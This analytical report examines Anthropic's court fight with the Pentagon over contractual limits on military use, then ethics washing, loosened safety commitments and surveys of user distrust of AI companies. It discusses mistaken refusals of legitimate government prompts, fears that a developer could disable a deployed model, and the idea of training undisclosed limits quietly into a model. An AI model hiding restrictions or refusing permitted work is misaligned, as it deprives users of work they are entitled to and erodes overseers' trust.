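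Anthropic's check is understandable. The same request can come from someone who wants to repair a program or someone who wants to break into it, so the company looks for evidence outside the conversation. But honest users bear most of the burden, since, as the engineer pointed out, criminals can use models that have no safeguards and require no application. His worry that a copy of his passport might leak is reasonable with any company that collects such documents. He also suggested that Anthropic might be trying to provoke regulation that would keep out competitors before its stock market listing, but he offered no evidence, and driving customers to a rival's model seems a poor way to keep competitors out.

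Companies can also monitor use without reading customers' prompts. Claude Gov, the US government's version of Claude, records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic can't see the scores, and the monitor can't block anything, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). This arrangement protects the customer's privacy well, but the Pentagon still suspected that Anthropic wanted control over military operations.

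### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for the Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War, were looser than its terms for the public, allowing offensive cyber operations, for example. But they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision.

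The California order describes the prohibitions as purely contractual, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't directly see how the military used Claude. The department didn't treat them as a danger at first. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

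That autumn the department asked Anthropic to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill without supervision, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI would make possible.

On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, saying he would otherwise either designate the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump attacked the limits as political bias, calling Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordering every federal agency to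 stop using its products. Hegseth attacked them as outside control, accusing the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March. In the four-page memorandum justifying it, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes one incident behind this fear. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's role in a sensitive operation, which press reports identified as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the question raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Before the designation, Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

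Michael also claimed that Anthropic wanted an approval role in military decisions. He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said in a meeting that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the prohibitions. Anthropic may have meant to offer flexibility, but an officer would reasonably dislike having to phone a company during an attack.

The government's lawyers also repeatedly cited an ordinary mistaken refusal as evidence that a supplier could obstruct the government. In 2025, Claude declined some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, because the agency was using the commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in the court record suggests that the agency suspected malice.

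### Two courts, two laws

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and they reached opposite results.

| | Federal court in California, 27 August 2026 | Federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 provision on military purchasing | A 2018 law on supply chains |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
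| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for its criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Anthropic's influence on Claude | It can't alter a model that the military has installed | It shapes each new version through training |
| Result | Struck down the designation | Upheld the designation |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had retreated from its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to deployed models. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Its only remaining argument specific to Anthropic was that the department couldn't trust a company that had criticised it in the press. Lin ruled that this was unlawful retaliation for speech, and noted that the government hadn't acted as though it feared sabotage. The day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about the contract, saying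 "we are very close here". The government later discussed working with Anthropic on Claude Mythos.

In April the Washington court, known as the D.C. Circuit, asked the parties whether and how Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. Anthropic said it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The court's majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the military can't keep using old versions indefinitely.

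The judges decided by two votes to one that this influence was enough. The 2018 law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Anthropic argued that "manipulate" implied hostile intent. The majority took it to mean only skilful arrangement or control, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court. The judges said they had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

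The majority rejected the retaliation claim mainly because of the timing. In the extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas observes that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the department signed contracts with it and tried to expand the relationship. It acted only when negotiations failed. This is a good reason to think the refusal mattered, but it doesn't rule out retaliation. The public criticism also sharpened in the last weeks of the negotiations, and Michael's memorandum lists Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the things that raised the risk.

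Judge Karen Henderson dissented. In her view, Congress meant to stop deceptive and subversive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The rulings don't formally contradict each other, because the laws differ. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law. On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A few days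 later, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had overturned rulings in favour of the government in three major cases since 2018. The designation stands in the meantime, and Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business as a result, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

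### How much control Anthropic has

Little evidence supports the fear that Anthropic could switch Claude off during a battle. According to evidence that the government did not rebut in the California case, Anthropic only supplies the model and can't access it, change it or shut it down afterwards. An installed model also doesn't change on its own.

Katsas nevertheless wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", which makes more sense as a worry about refusals. A model that has learned to decline certain requests could decline one during an operation without anyone at Anthropic intervening, as happened in a far less urgent setting at the public health agency. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before they approve it, and competing models also refuse some requests. The risk of refusals is therefore a reason to test every supplier's model thoroughly,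 but a weak reason to single out Anthropic.

The worry about future versions is harder to dismiss. Government lawyers told Lin that AI models are "staggeringly enormous and opaque", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026), and testers can miss behaviour that appears only in rare situations. The hidden limit in Fable 5 applied to a commercial service running under Anthropic's control, but a military buyer who read about it could reasonably have asked whether the next version of Claude Gov would have one too.

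The Pentagon was right that Anthropic wanted to rule out two uses the government considered lawful, since Anthropic said so itself. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, argues that this creates operational uncertainty when the military depends on the supplier. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed the department was free to do, but it is not evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its own product. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to a competitor.

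Anthropic had written these limits into its contracts and defended them in public, so secrecy can't explain the Pentagon's distrust. Under the majority's reading of the law, this openness didn't help Anthropic in court either. If that reading stands, a developer with similar objections will have less reason to state them in a contract and more reason to train them quietly into the model, where they would be much harder for the Pentagon to detect.

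## Ethics boards, moral-judgment systems and ethics washing

Anthropic wrote its two limits on military use into contracts and defended them in court, while other companies announce principles that nobody inside the company has to follow. The public can seldom tell binding commitments from nonbinding ones when they are announced, and people who remember empty promises may dismiss the binding ones too.

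### What counts as ethics washing

Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025), in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, define ethics washing as an organisation advertising its ethics and then not acting accordingly. A company that behaves badly but never mentions ethics therefore isn't ethics washing. The gap between words and conduct also has to be large enough to matter. Biddle and colleagues leave open how large that is, but suggest weighing the size of the gap against the harm it could do. Exaggerating the tests on software that police use to make arrests is worse than exaggerating the length of a staff training course.

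Some scholars define ethics washing by its motive, such as a desire for good publicity or to head off regulation. Biddle and colleagues focus on behaviour instead because outsiders can observe it. Defining ethics washing by motive would also wrongly include a company that advertises a good safeguard for the publicity, and it would exclude the harm that, as Robin Berjon points out, people have done with good intentions.

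The behavioural definition has a drawback, which is that a company that tried hard and failed also shows a gap between words and conduct. These invented examples separate the cases:

| | What the company says | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics washing | "Our ethics board reviews every launch." | The board never sees most launches |
| Sincere failure | "Our ethics board reviews every launch." | The board reviews a launch and misses a serious fault |
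| Weak but real measure | "Our ethics board advises on some launches." | The board advises on three a year, and the company changes one |

A weak measure becomes ethics washing if the company advertises it as a strong one. A sincere failure also becomes ethics washing if the company learns that its reviews don't work but keeps boasting about them.

Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, argues that critics can also go too far by treating all ethics work as a fraud because some companies misuse it. She traces this "ethics bashing" to three mistakes: seeing ethics as a communications strategy, seeing philosophy as a rival to political organising, and dismissing moral philosophy as ivory-tower talk. She sees moral philosophy as a way to compare policies, including corporate self-regulation. Complaining that an ethics board can't stop a project is itself an ethical criticism,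 so critics who dismiss ethics as only public relations have a harder time explaining what is wrong with the board.

Harcourt (2026), in *Expert Comment*, adds that criticism of AI can let people avoid their own responsibility for the values these systems embody. Ethics bashing also has a more practical drawback, because a company gains no trust by giving its ethics board power if the public distrusts every board equally.

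### Google's advisory council

On 26 March 2019, Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to help it apply the AI principles it had published the year before. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) named eight members, including the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson and a former US deputy secretary of state. The council was to meet four times that year to discuss subjects such as facial recognition, and Google planned to publish a summary.

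Two of the members drew objections, MIT Technology Review reported. Dyan Gibbens ran a company that developed autonomous systems for the defence industry, and thousands of Google employees had already protested against supplying the US Air Force with AI for drone imaging. The angrier objections were to Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. On 1 April a group of employees published an open letter that described her views as "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant", according to Fortune (2019). They also accused Google of valuing "proximity to power" over the wellbeing of the people she opposed (extracts in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James*).

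Common Dreams (2019) reported that nearly 2,500 employees and more than 300 outsiders signed the petition. Google ended the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before it had ever met.

Other critics were more concerned with the council's powers than with its membership. Kelsey Piper of Vox, quoted in AI Business' *Google's AI Ethics Board Closes After One Week*, called membership an "unpaid, toothless position". MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* collected advice from other experts. Sam Gregory, of the human rights group Witness, wanted a group with authority to say no to projects. Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme, doubted that four meetings a year could change any product. The writer Adam Greenfield was glad the "fig leaf" was gone, because he couldn't imagine any such panel restraining the market. His view comes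 close to ethics bashing, since it would apply to every possible council.

Giving the council a veto would have satisfied Gregory but worsened the employees' complaint, because James would have shared that power. The protest that ended the council was about its membership, so ethics washing explains only part of the anger.

It is also doubtful that the council was ethics washing. The journalist Karen Hao called it "the most acute example" in AI, and Biddle and colleagues consider it a good illustration because it was outside the company, met rarely and gave advice that Google's engineers could ignore. But Google had promised only that the council would provide "diverse perspectives to inform our work", and non-binding advice would have kept that promise, though nobody knows whether Google would have listened to it.

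*What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC* (Bryson, 2019) describes the plans for the council differently from the critics. Members were to spend the first meeting, a full day, looking for faults in a facial recognition policy that Google had drafted, and the company said it had picked people who would be forceful and critical. Bryson had accepted a seat, so she had reason to think well of the council. Still, her account suggests that Google meant the council seriously, though it had no real power, and it is unproven whether the council was a sham.

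The employees were already suspicious of Google before the council existed, and had walked out the previous November over its handling of sexual misconduct. But the petition about James came only after Google made her an adviser on ethics, so the appointment added to their distrust.

### Axon's ethics board

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an ethics board that lasted for years and got results. Its 12 members included academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), nine of them listed their achievements: Axon had kept facial recognition out of its products, withdrawn a tool that collected data from social media, and supported laws on licence-plate readers.

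Axon's ethics board spent more than a year on a proposal to arm drones with Tasers. Under the proposal at that stage, police would use a drone only where it might save them from firing a gun. In spring 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against even a small pilot. Its members knew that Axon could overrule them, so they also worked out what controls a responsible pilot would need and started writing a public report.

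On 2 June 2022, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a much bigger plan to install Taser drones in schools and other public places, together with cameras and AI surveillance to activate them. Fortune (2022) reported that the drone could ram the attacker if the Taser failed. Axon's ethics board had never considered drones as an answer to mass shootings. Its former chair, Barry Friedman, said he had "begged" Smith not to go public without consulting the board, which its operating principles required, according to The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023).

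The nine members resigned on 6 June, saying they had "lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner". Axon halted the project the same day. Smith said he had meant to "initiate a conversation", Balsamo reported for the Associated Press.

The board members' distrust was deserved on at least one point, because Axon had broken its commitment to consult them. The board also made that breach much more visible. A company without an ethics board could have announced the same drones and faced criticism only from outsiders, who could not have cited a broken promise. A real safeguard can therefore produce more public distrust than no safeguard, while leaving the public better informed.

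Axon did not drop the idea after the pause. The Markup found that in April 2023 the company was still writing about robots with "less-lethal" payloads. That July, Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian drone maker. The old board's reports no longer appeared to be on Axon's website.

Axon also returned to facial recognition, and in December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began a trial of Axon body cameras that use it. Friedman was concerned that the company was moving ahead without enough public debate, testing or expert vetting, according to an Associated Press report in the Daily Herald. Smith (2025), in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, reminded readers that in 2019 "we said no" to the technology. Axon did say no, but the ethics board had led it to that decision. Axon was still using the board's best-known success as evidence of the company's caution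 more than three years after most of the board had resigned.

### Whether the board had power

Biddle and colleagues argue that an ethics office is more than a symbol if, and only if, it has power inside the organisation. They borrow their account of power from a 1971 theory of how departments come to depend on one another. An office has power if it copes with uncertainty for the organisation, would be hard to replace, and is central to other people's work. They apply this to Google's council, which fails easily. Axon's board is a harder case:

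| Condition | Evidence that the board met it | Evidence that it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Copes with uncertainty | It shaped decisions about risky products, such as facial recognition | Smith announced the school drones without asking it |
| Hard to replace | It had expertise in civil rights and policing from outside the company | Axon had a new council within about three months |
| Central | Axon stopped the drone project when most members left | The rest of the business carried on, with over $1.5 billion in revenue expected for 2023 |

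Biddle and colleagues write that an office which meets all three conditions to some degree has some power. By that standard, the board was more than a symbol. It resembles what they call a selectively committed office, whose principles the organisation follows until they become inconvenient. (They also describe offices that are too small for the job and offices that help to cover up misconduct.)

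But Biddle and colleagues also write that removing a powerful office would significantly disrupt the organisation, and Axon managed without its board. This standard seems too strict, because the board persuaded Axon to keep facial recognition off police cameras even though the company could have ignored it. Biddle and colleagues accept that an office without power might do some good, but they would still call it performative, and that word doesn't seem to fit a board that changed what the company sold.

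Influence that rests on persuasion is easily lost, however. An ethics office gains lasting power, they argue, when someone outside the office can penalize the company for ignoring it. This could be customers, a government, or people the company needs, such as investors and employees who are hard to replace. Google's employees used this kind of power in 2019 to get rid of a council.

Biddle and colleagues list questions for investigators that are probably more useful than their theory: whether the ethics office can refuse to approve a project, whether it has ever done so, what its budget is, who can dismiss its members, and whether former employees may criticise the company. They think a company that advertises its ethics owes people answers. If it won't give them, that is a reason to suspect ethics washing, though not proof.

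The Markup asked Axon questions like these in 2023. The company said its new council was independent, but an Axon executive vice president led it. Axon would not let council members give interviews and did not say directly whether they were advising on the drones. Axon's website had no reports from the council and did not include its operating rules. Suspicion of the new council was reasonable by Biddle and colleagues' test.

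### Ethics built into a machine

Some researchers have tried to put the ethics into the machine, where no executive can forget to consult it. The best-known early design is the "ethical governor" for armed robots, which the roboticist Ronald Arkin developed at Georgia Tech with US Army funding. Arkin hoped that robots might one day break the laws of war less often than frightened or vengeful soldiers do. Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan described a prototype in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (2009). The name comes from the governor on a steam engine, which stops the engine running too fast. The software sits between the part of the robot that proposes an attack and the weapon, and works roughly like this:

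1. It turns sensor readings and mission data into statements, such as "the target is an enemy vehicle" or "the target is in a cemetery".
2. It compares these with a list of prohibitions taken from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. If the attack would violate even one, the robot may not fire.
3. It checks whether the mission's orders actually require force against this target. If they don't, the robot may not fire.
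4. It estimates the harm to civilians from different weapons, aiming points and firing positions, and looks for the option that does the least harm and still achieves the military purpose.
5. It gives permission to fire only if an acceptable option exists. A human operator can overrule it but has to accept responsibility for doing so.

In one simulated mission, the governor withheld fire from enemy fighters because they had gathered in a cemetery.

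The roboticist Noel Sharkey objected that no sensor could reliably tell a fighter from a civilian, and that a robot that mistakes a farmer for a fighter in step 1 will apply every later rule to the wrong description. He also doubted that anyone could program a robot to judge whether a military gain is worth a number of civilian lives. Human Rights Watch raised similar doubts in *Losing Humanity* (2012) and called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Arkin accepted that the technology was not ready and favoured a moratorium until it could outperform human soldiers.

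The governor isn't ethics washing by the behavioural definition, because its rules would change what the robot does, but its label is more questionable. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), Sharkey called words like "ethical" "linguistic Trojan horses" when applied to machines, because they bring in human qualities that the machine lacks. "Legal compliance filter" would describe the five steps better and would probably alarm fewer people. That name would not reassure someone who thinks a machine should never decide to kill. A better governor may even be unwelcome to that person, since it makes such machines easier to deploy.

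Delphi was a much gentler project but attracted more ridicule. In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, put it online for anyone to try. Liwei Jiang and colleagues had trained its language model on 1.7 million examples of people's moral judgements (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021). Users typed in an action and got a verdict. Delphi rated helping a friend as good, for example, but helping a friend spread fake news as bad. Human evaluators agreed with about 92% of its answers to new test questions.

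Users soon found that Delphi rated committing genocide as acceptable if it made everybody happy. It described a white man walking towards you at night as fine, but a Black man doing the same as "concerning". Screenshots of these answers spread widely.

The researchers replied that Delphi was an experiment in predicting what people would say about a situation, and that nobody should take moral advice from it. They added clearer warnings, which visitors had to accept before asking anything, and released new versions that did better on race and gender. They also argued that other AI systems were already making morally loaded decisions without any training in ethics, so the problem needed study. Zeerak Talat and colleagues answered in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) that a system which calls an action wrong is making a moral judgement, whatever its makers call it, and that averaging a crowd's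 opinions doesn't give the result moral authority.

The bad answers that spread online were a poor guide to how often Delphi went wrong. Even if its 92% accuracy held for the public's questions, a million questions would produce 80,000 bad answers, and the few that spread were the worst that people could provoke. But the critics also had a point. The researchers had named their system after an oracle and invited the public to "Ask Delphi", and it replied with unqualified verdicts. A version that said "most people in our survey would call this rude" would have been less entertaining but harder to mistake for a moral authority.

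### False boasts and false denials

In *AI-washing*, Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025) tested whether people distrust a company that says one thing and does another. They asked 401 Americans to imagine buying health insurance from a fictitious company that said either that it used AI or that it didn't. In the scenario, the customers later fell ill, and the insurance paid less than they had expected. They then learned whether the company had used AI to calculate their cover. The table gives average ratings on seven-point scales.

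| The company said | The truth | Attitude to the company | Would renew | Felt betrayed |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| "We don't use AI" | No AI | 3.39 | 3.06 | 4.37 |
| "We don't use AI" | AI | 2.12 | 1.95 | 5.51 |
| "We use AI" | AI | 2.49 | 2.04 | 5.06 |
| "We use AI" | No AI | 2.44 | 2.22 | 5.20 |

A company that falsely denied using AI scored 1.27 points lower on attitude than one that truthfully said it used none, a large effect (d = 0.97). Falsely claiming to use AI made almost no difference compared with truthfully claiming to use it. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla suggest that people now expect companies to exaggerate their use of AI, and see hiding it as more sinister.

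There is another explanation. Each comparison keeps the company's claim the same and changes whether it used AI, so it mixes the effect of lying with the effect of having a computer decide your medical cover. The company behind the false denial lied and used AI. The boaster lied but did not use AI, which many people would have preferred. If the two effects simply add up, then:

lying + using AI = 3.39 − 2.12 = 1.27

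lying − using AI = 2.49 − 2.44 = 0.05

Solving these gives a penalty of 0.66 points for lying and 0.61 for using AI. On this reading, people punished the boast and the denial equally, but relief that no AI was involved masked the punishment for the boast. The betrayal ratings give similar penalties of 0.64 points for lying and 0.50 for using AI. Four averages aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Repeating the experiment with a kind of AI that customers like would help, because the false boast should then do more damage if this reading is right.

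The experiment tested claims about using AI, not about ethics. It has some bearing on hidden safeguards, where a company also conceals something it does. An empty ethics board is more like a false claim to use AI, but the experiment does not show that people don't mind such a board.

There is little research on ethics washing. In April 2024, Biddle and colleagues searched a large academic database and found only 20 English-language documents with the term in their title, abstract or keywords. The closest experimental evidence is probably on environmental advertising. In *Perceived Greenwashing* (2014), Nyilasy, Gangadharbatla and Paladino found that a company with a poor environmental record made a worse impression if it ran green advertisements. Even a company with a good record made a better impression with no advertising at all than with green advertising. If this carries over to AI, even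 a sincere company could lose some trust by boasting about its ethics. An experiment could test this by telling people that a company has a real ethics board, a token one or none, and varying whether the company advertises it.

### Safety promises that companies loosened

A company can also keep a promise for years and then change it. Google's 2018 AI principles, which remained in place after the council meant to help apply them was gone, listed uses that Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. Google removed the list in February 2025. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, two senior executives, cited global competition over AI and said that democracies should lead its development.

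Two months later, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which safeguards a dangerous model needs. The new version allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce any adjustment publicly.

Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy caused the most bitterness. The first version, from September 2023, linked levels of dangerous capability to the safeguards each would need. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, the policy said that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, also describes this as a commitment to pause. Anthropic dropped the commitment on 24 February 2026.

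Anthropic (2026) said in its announcement that it had learned about the policy's benefits and shortcomings over more than two years, and that it wanted its decisions to be more transparent and accountable. According to Firstpost, it was blunter with Business Insider, blaming "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the old commitment with a safety roadmap, published risk reports with rules for outside review, and recommendations for the whole industry. An appendix covers commitments related to competitors. The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic publishes a copy of each revision with the changes marked.

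Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. One critic recalled more than a dozen conversations in which Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding.

By the behavioural definition, an open change of policy isn't ethics washing, because the company has changed its claim along with its plans. The period before the change is more questionable, because Anthropic gained trust for more than two years from a promise to stop if necessary, then withdrew the promise as competition gave it more to lose by stopping. Competition is a serious reason, since a pause by one company may achieve little if its rivals carry on. But the competition was foreseeable in 2023, and a promise to pause only if competitors did the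 same would have been more honest. OpenAI's clause protects people less than Anthropic's original commitment did, but it tells them in advance when OpenAI might relax its rules.

Public commitments are credible only if breaking them hurts the company that made them. Anthropic lost some goodwill among people who care about AI safety, but apparently little else. It raised more than $81 billion in its initial public offering on 19 November 2026, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*. The day before, Nobel laureates and other prominent scientists had joined a public statement about the risks Anthropic was taking. The Center for AI Safety, which also publishes the newsletter, led the statement, which now has more than 1,000 signatories. Mowshowitz (2026) had written in October, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, that a company can be the best available and still not be good enough.

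Anthropic did pause on 30 November, stopping the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This pause is narrower than the one it promised in 2023, which also covered training. Still, pausing when no commitment required it is better evidence of sincerity than a promise alone. But nobody outside the company can hold Anthropic to the pause, and it could resume releases next month without breaking any commitment.

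## Posts and surveys on how common the distrust is

Many people who accused Anthropic of breaking its word follow AI companies closely, so their reaction may not be typical. In February 2026, only 6% of US adults said they ever used Claude, according to the Pew Research Center report *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Online posts are good evidence of what angry people object to, but surveys are better for estimating how many people agree with them. Pollsters rarely ask about particular safeguards, however.

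### The Keep4o posts

Keep4o was a campaign to save GPT-4o, the ChatGPT model that OpenAI first removed in August 2025, soon brought back, and retired in February 2026. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts on X that used the campaign's hashtag between 1 August 2025 and 31 March 2026. They came from 6,270 accounts and were in 38 languages. Wu left out replies, reposts and quote posts, then set aside posts too vague to interpret, such as a bare "exactly". That left 57,419 posts. A language model, GPT-4o mini, gave each of them one main theme from a list that Wu had defined:

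| Theme | What the posts discuss | Share of posts |
|---|---|---:|
| Platform response and trust | How OpenAI handled the dispute | 15.3% |
| Experiences with GPT-4o | Companionship, creative work, practical help | 14.9% |
| Collective action | Petitions and campaigning | 10.9% |
| User rights and AI governance | Who should decide about changes to a model | 9.7% |
| Distinctive value of GPT-4o | What made the model hard to replace | 9.5% |
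| Model configuration interventions | Routing, safety mechanisms and other changes to the model's behaviour | 7.9% |
| Model transition management | Notice periods and replacement | 6.7% |
| Alternatives | Switching to other models | 2.3% |
| Unassigned | No clear main theme | 22.8% |

The 15.3% covers posts with opinions on whether OpenAI listened to complaints and explained itself, so it is not the share of posts by people who distrust OpenAI because of a safeguard. Much of the dispute was about losing a favourite model. Posting surged when OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August and reached its highest level around the retirement in February.

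The 7.9% is more relevant here because it includes complaints about the safety routing that angered ChatGPT users in September 2025. But each post got only one theme, so a post about both routing and OpenAI's silence might appear under either heading. In a separate classification of demands by GPT-4o mini, 5,746 posts (10.0%) called on OpenAI to stop, reverse or make up for such interventions. Of these, 39% argued that the alternatives were not as good and 30% cited GPT-4o's style or the quality of its answers, while only 15% appealed to users' rights.

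Many campaigners also expressed trust in the model itself. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it, 37% cited trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship. The Decoder reports that Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University studied 1,482 Keep4o posts and found people grieving for the model as they would for a dead friend. These users may trust GPT-4o but distrust OpenAI.

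### How far to rely on the coding

Wu has so far tested only how reliably the coders identified the reasons people gave, not the themes or demands. Five language models and one person, who had not helped to write the definitions, each coded the same 200 posts. Wu measured their agreement with kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

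Suppose two coders each apply a label to 30% of posts. They would agree by chance on 0.3² + 0.7² = 58% of them. If they agree on 85%, kappa is (0.85 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.64.

For the six main reasons, kappa among the five models ranged from 0.64 to 0.76, which is reasonable agreement. But language models may make the same mistakes, so the comparison with a person matters more. Kappa between the person and the majority of the models ranged from 0.52 to 0.80. The sample is small, and one person's reading is a weak standard for posts in 38 languages.

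The ranking of themes is even less certain. Only 239 posts separate the top theme from the second, and 13,085 posts have no theme, more than in any single theme. Slightly different definitions could put "Experiences with GPT-4o" first. It's safer to conclude that OpenAI's handling of the dispute was one of the two or three most common subjects.

### Why a hashtag can't show how common a view is

Even if every post were coded correctly, the posts would not show how common the distrust is, because people who preferred GPT-5 had no reason to use a hashtag that asks OpenAI to keep GPT-4o. Some of them may have argued with the campaigners in replies, but Wu excluded replies.

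The average account posted about ten times, but campaigners wanted to be noticed and may have posted more. Wu does not report how unevenly people posted, but if 300 accounts had posted 100 times each, they would have written almost half the collection. The posts had 58 million views, but a view doesn't mean the reader agreed.

The number of accounts also seems tiny beside the number of users. In Pew's survey, 44% of US adults said they used ChatGPT, which is more than 110 million people. Even if every Keep4o account had belonged to a different American, that would be about 1 in 18,000 of those users. But most people who dislike a product never post about it, so the true share of users who distrusted OpenAI over GPT-4o could be far higher, and we can't estimate it from the posts.

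### Replika before and after a restriction

A before-and-after comparison is more informative because it shows what people posted before they had anything to protest. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison for Replika, an app that offers an AI friend or romantic partner. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexually inappropriate content. The company tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play worldwide without warning users, so Replikas that had flirted the day before now replied "let's change the subject".

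De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts by 3,784 people on Reddit forums about Replika in January and February 2023, and used language models to label their mood:

| | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts that mention "refund" | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |
| Posts that mention mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |

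The number of negative posts rose sixfold, but the total number of posts rose fourfold, so the negative share rose from about 25% to 38%. Counting only negative posts would greatly exaggerate the change in the forums' mood.

The researchers then checked whether posts usually become more negative in February. The average daily share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points in 2023 and fell by 1 point over the same weeks of 2022, which suggests that the restriction raised the share by about 12 points. After a different Replika update in June 2023, the share fell by 4 points, so users did not react negatively to every update.

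These comparisons make it likely that the events of February 2023 caused the anger, but they can't separate the effect of the restriction from the effects of its sudden arrival, the lack of explanation or the news from Italy. The people posting may also have changed. If angry users started posting for the first time, the mood on the forums would worsen even if no regular member changed their mind.

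The labels don't measure distrust either. When two of the researchers read 100 posts that a model had labelled as sad, they found explicit sadness in 65, and in 40 the user linked it to losing their Replika altogether. Refund requests are closer to a judgement of the company, but someone can want their money back without suspecting dishonesty. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a later comparison found negative reactions to both the Replika restriction and OpenAI's switch to GPT-5, but more sadness and sense of loss among Replika users.

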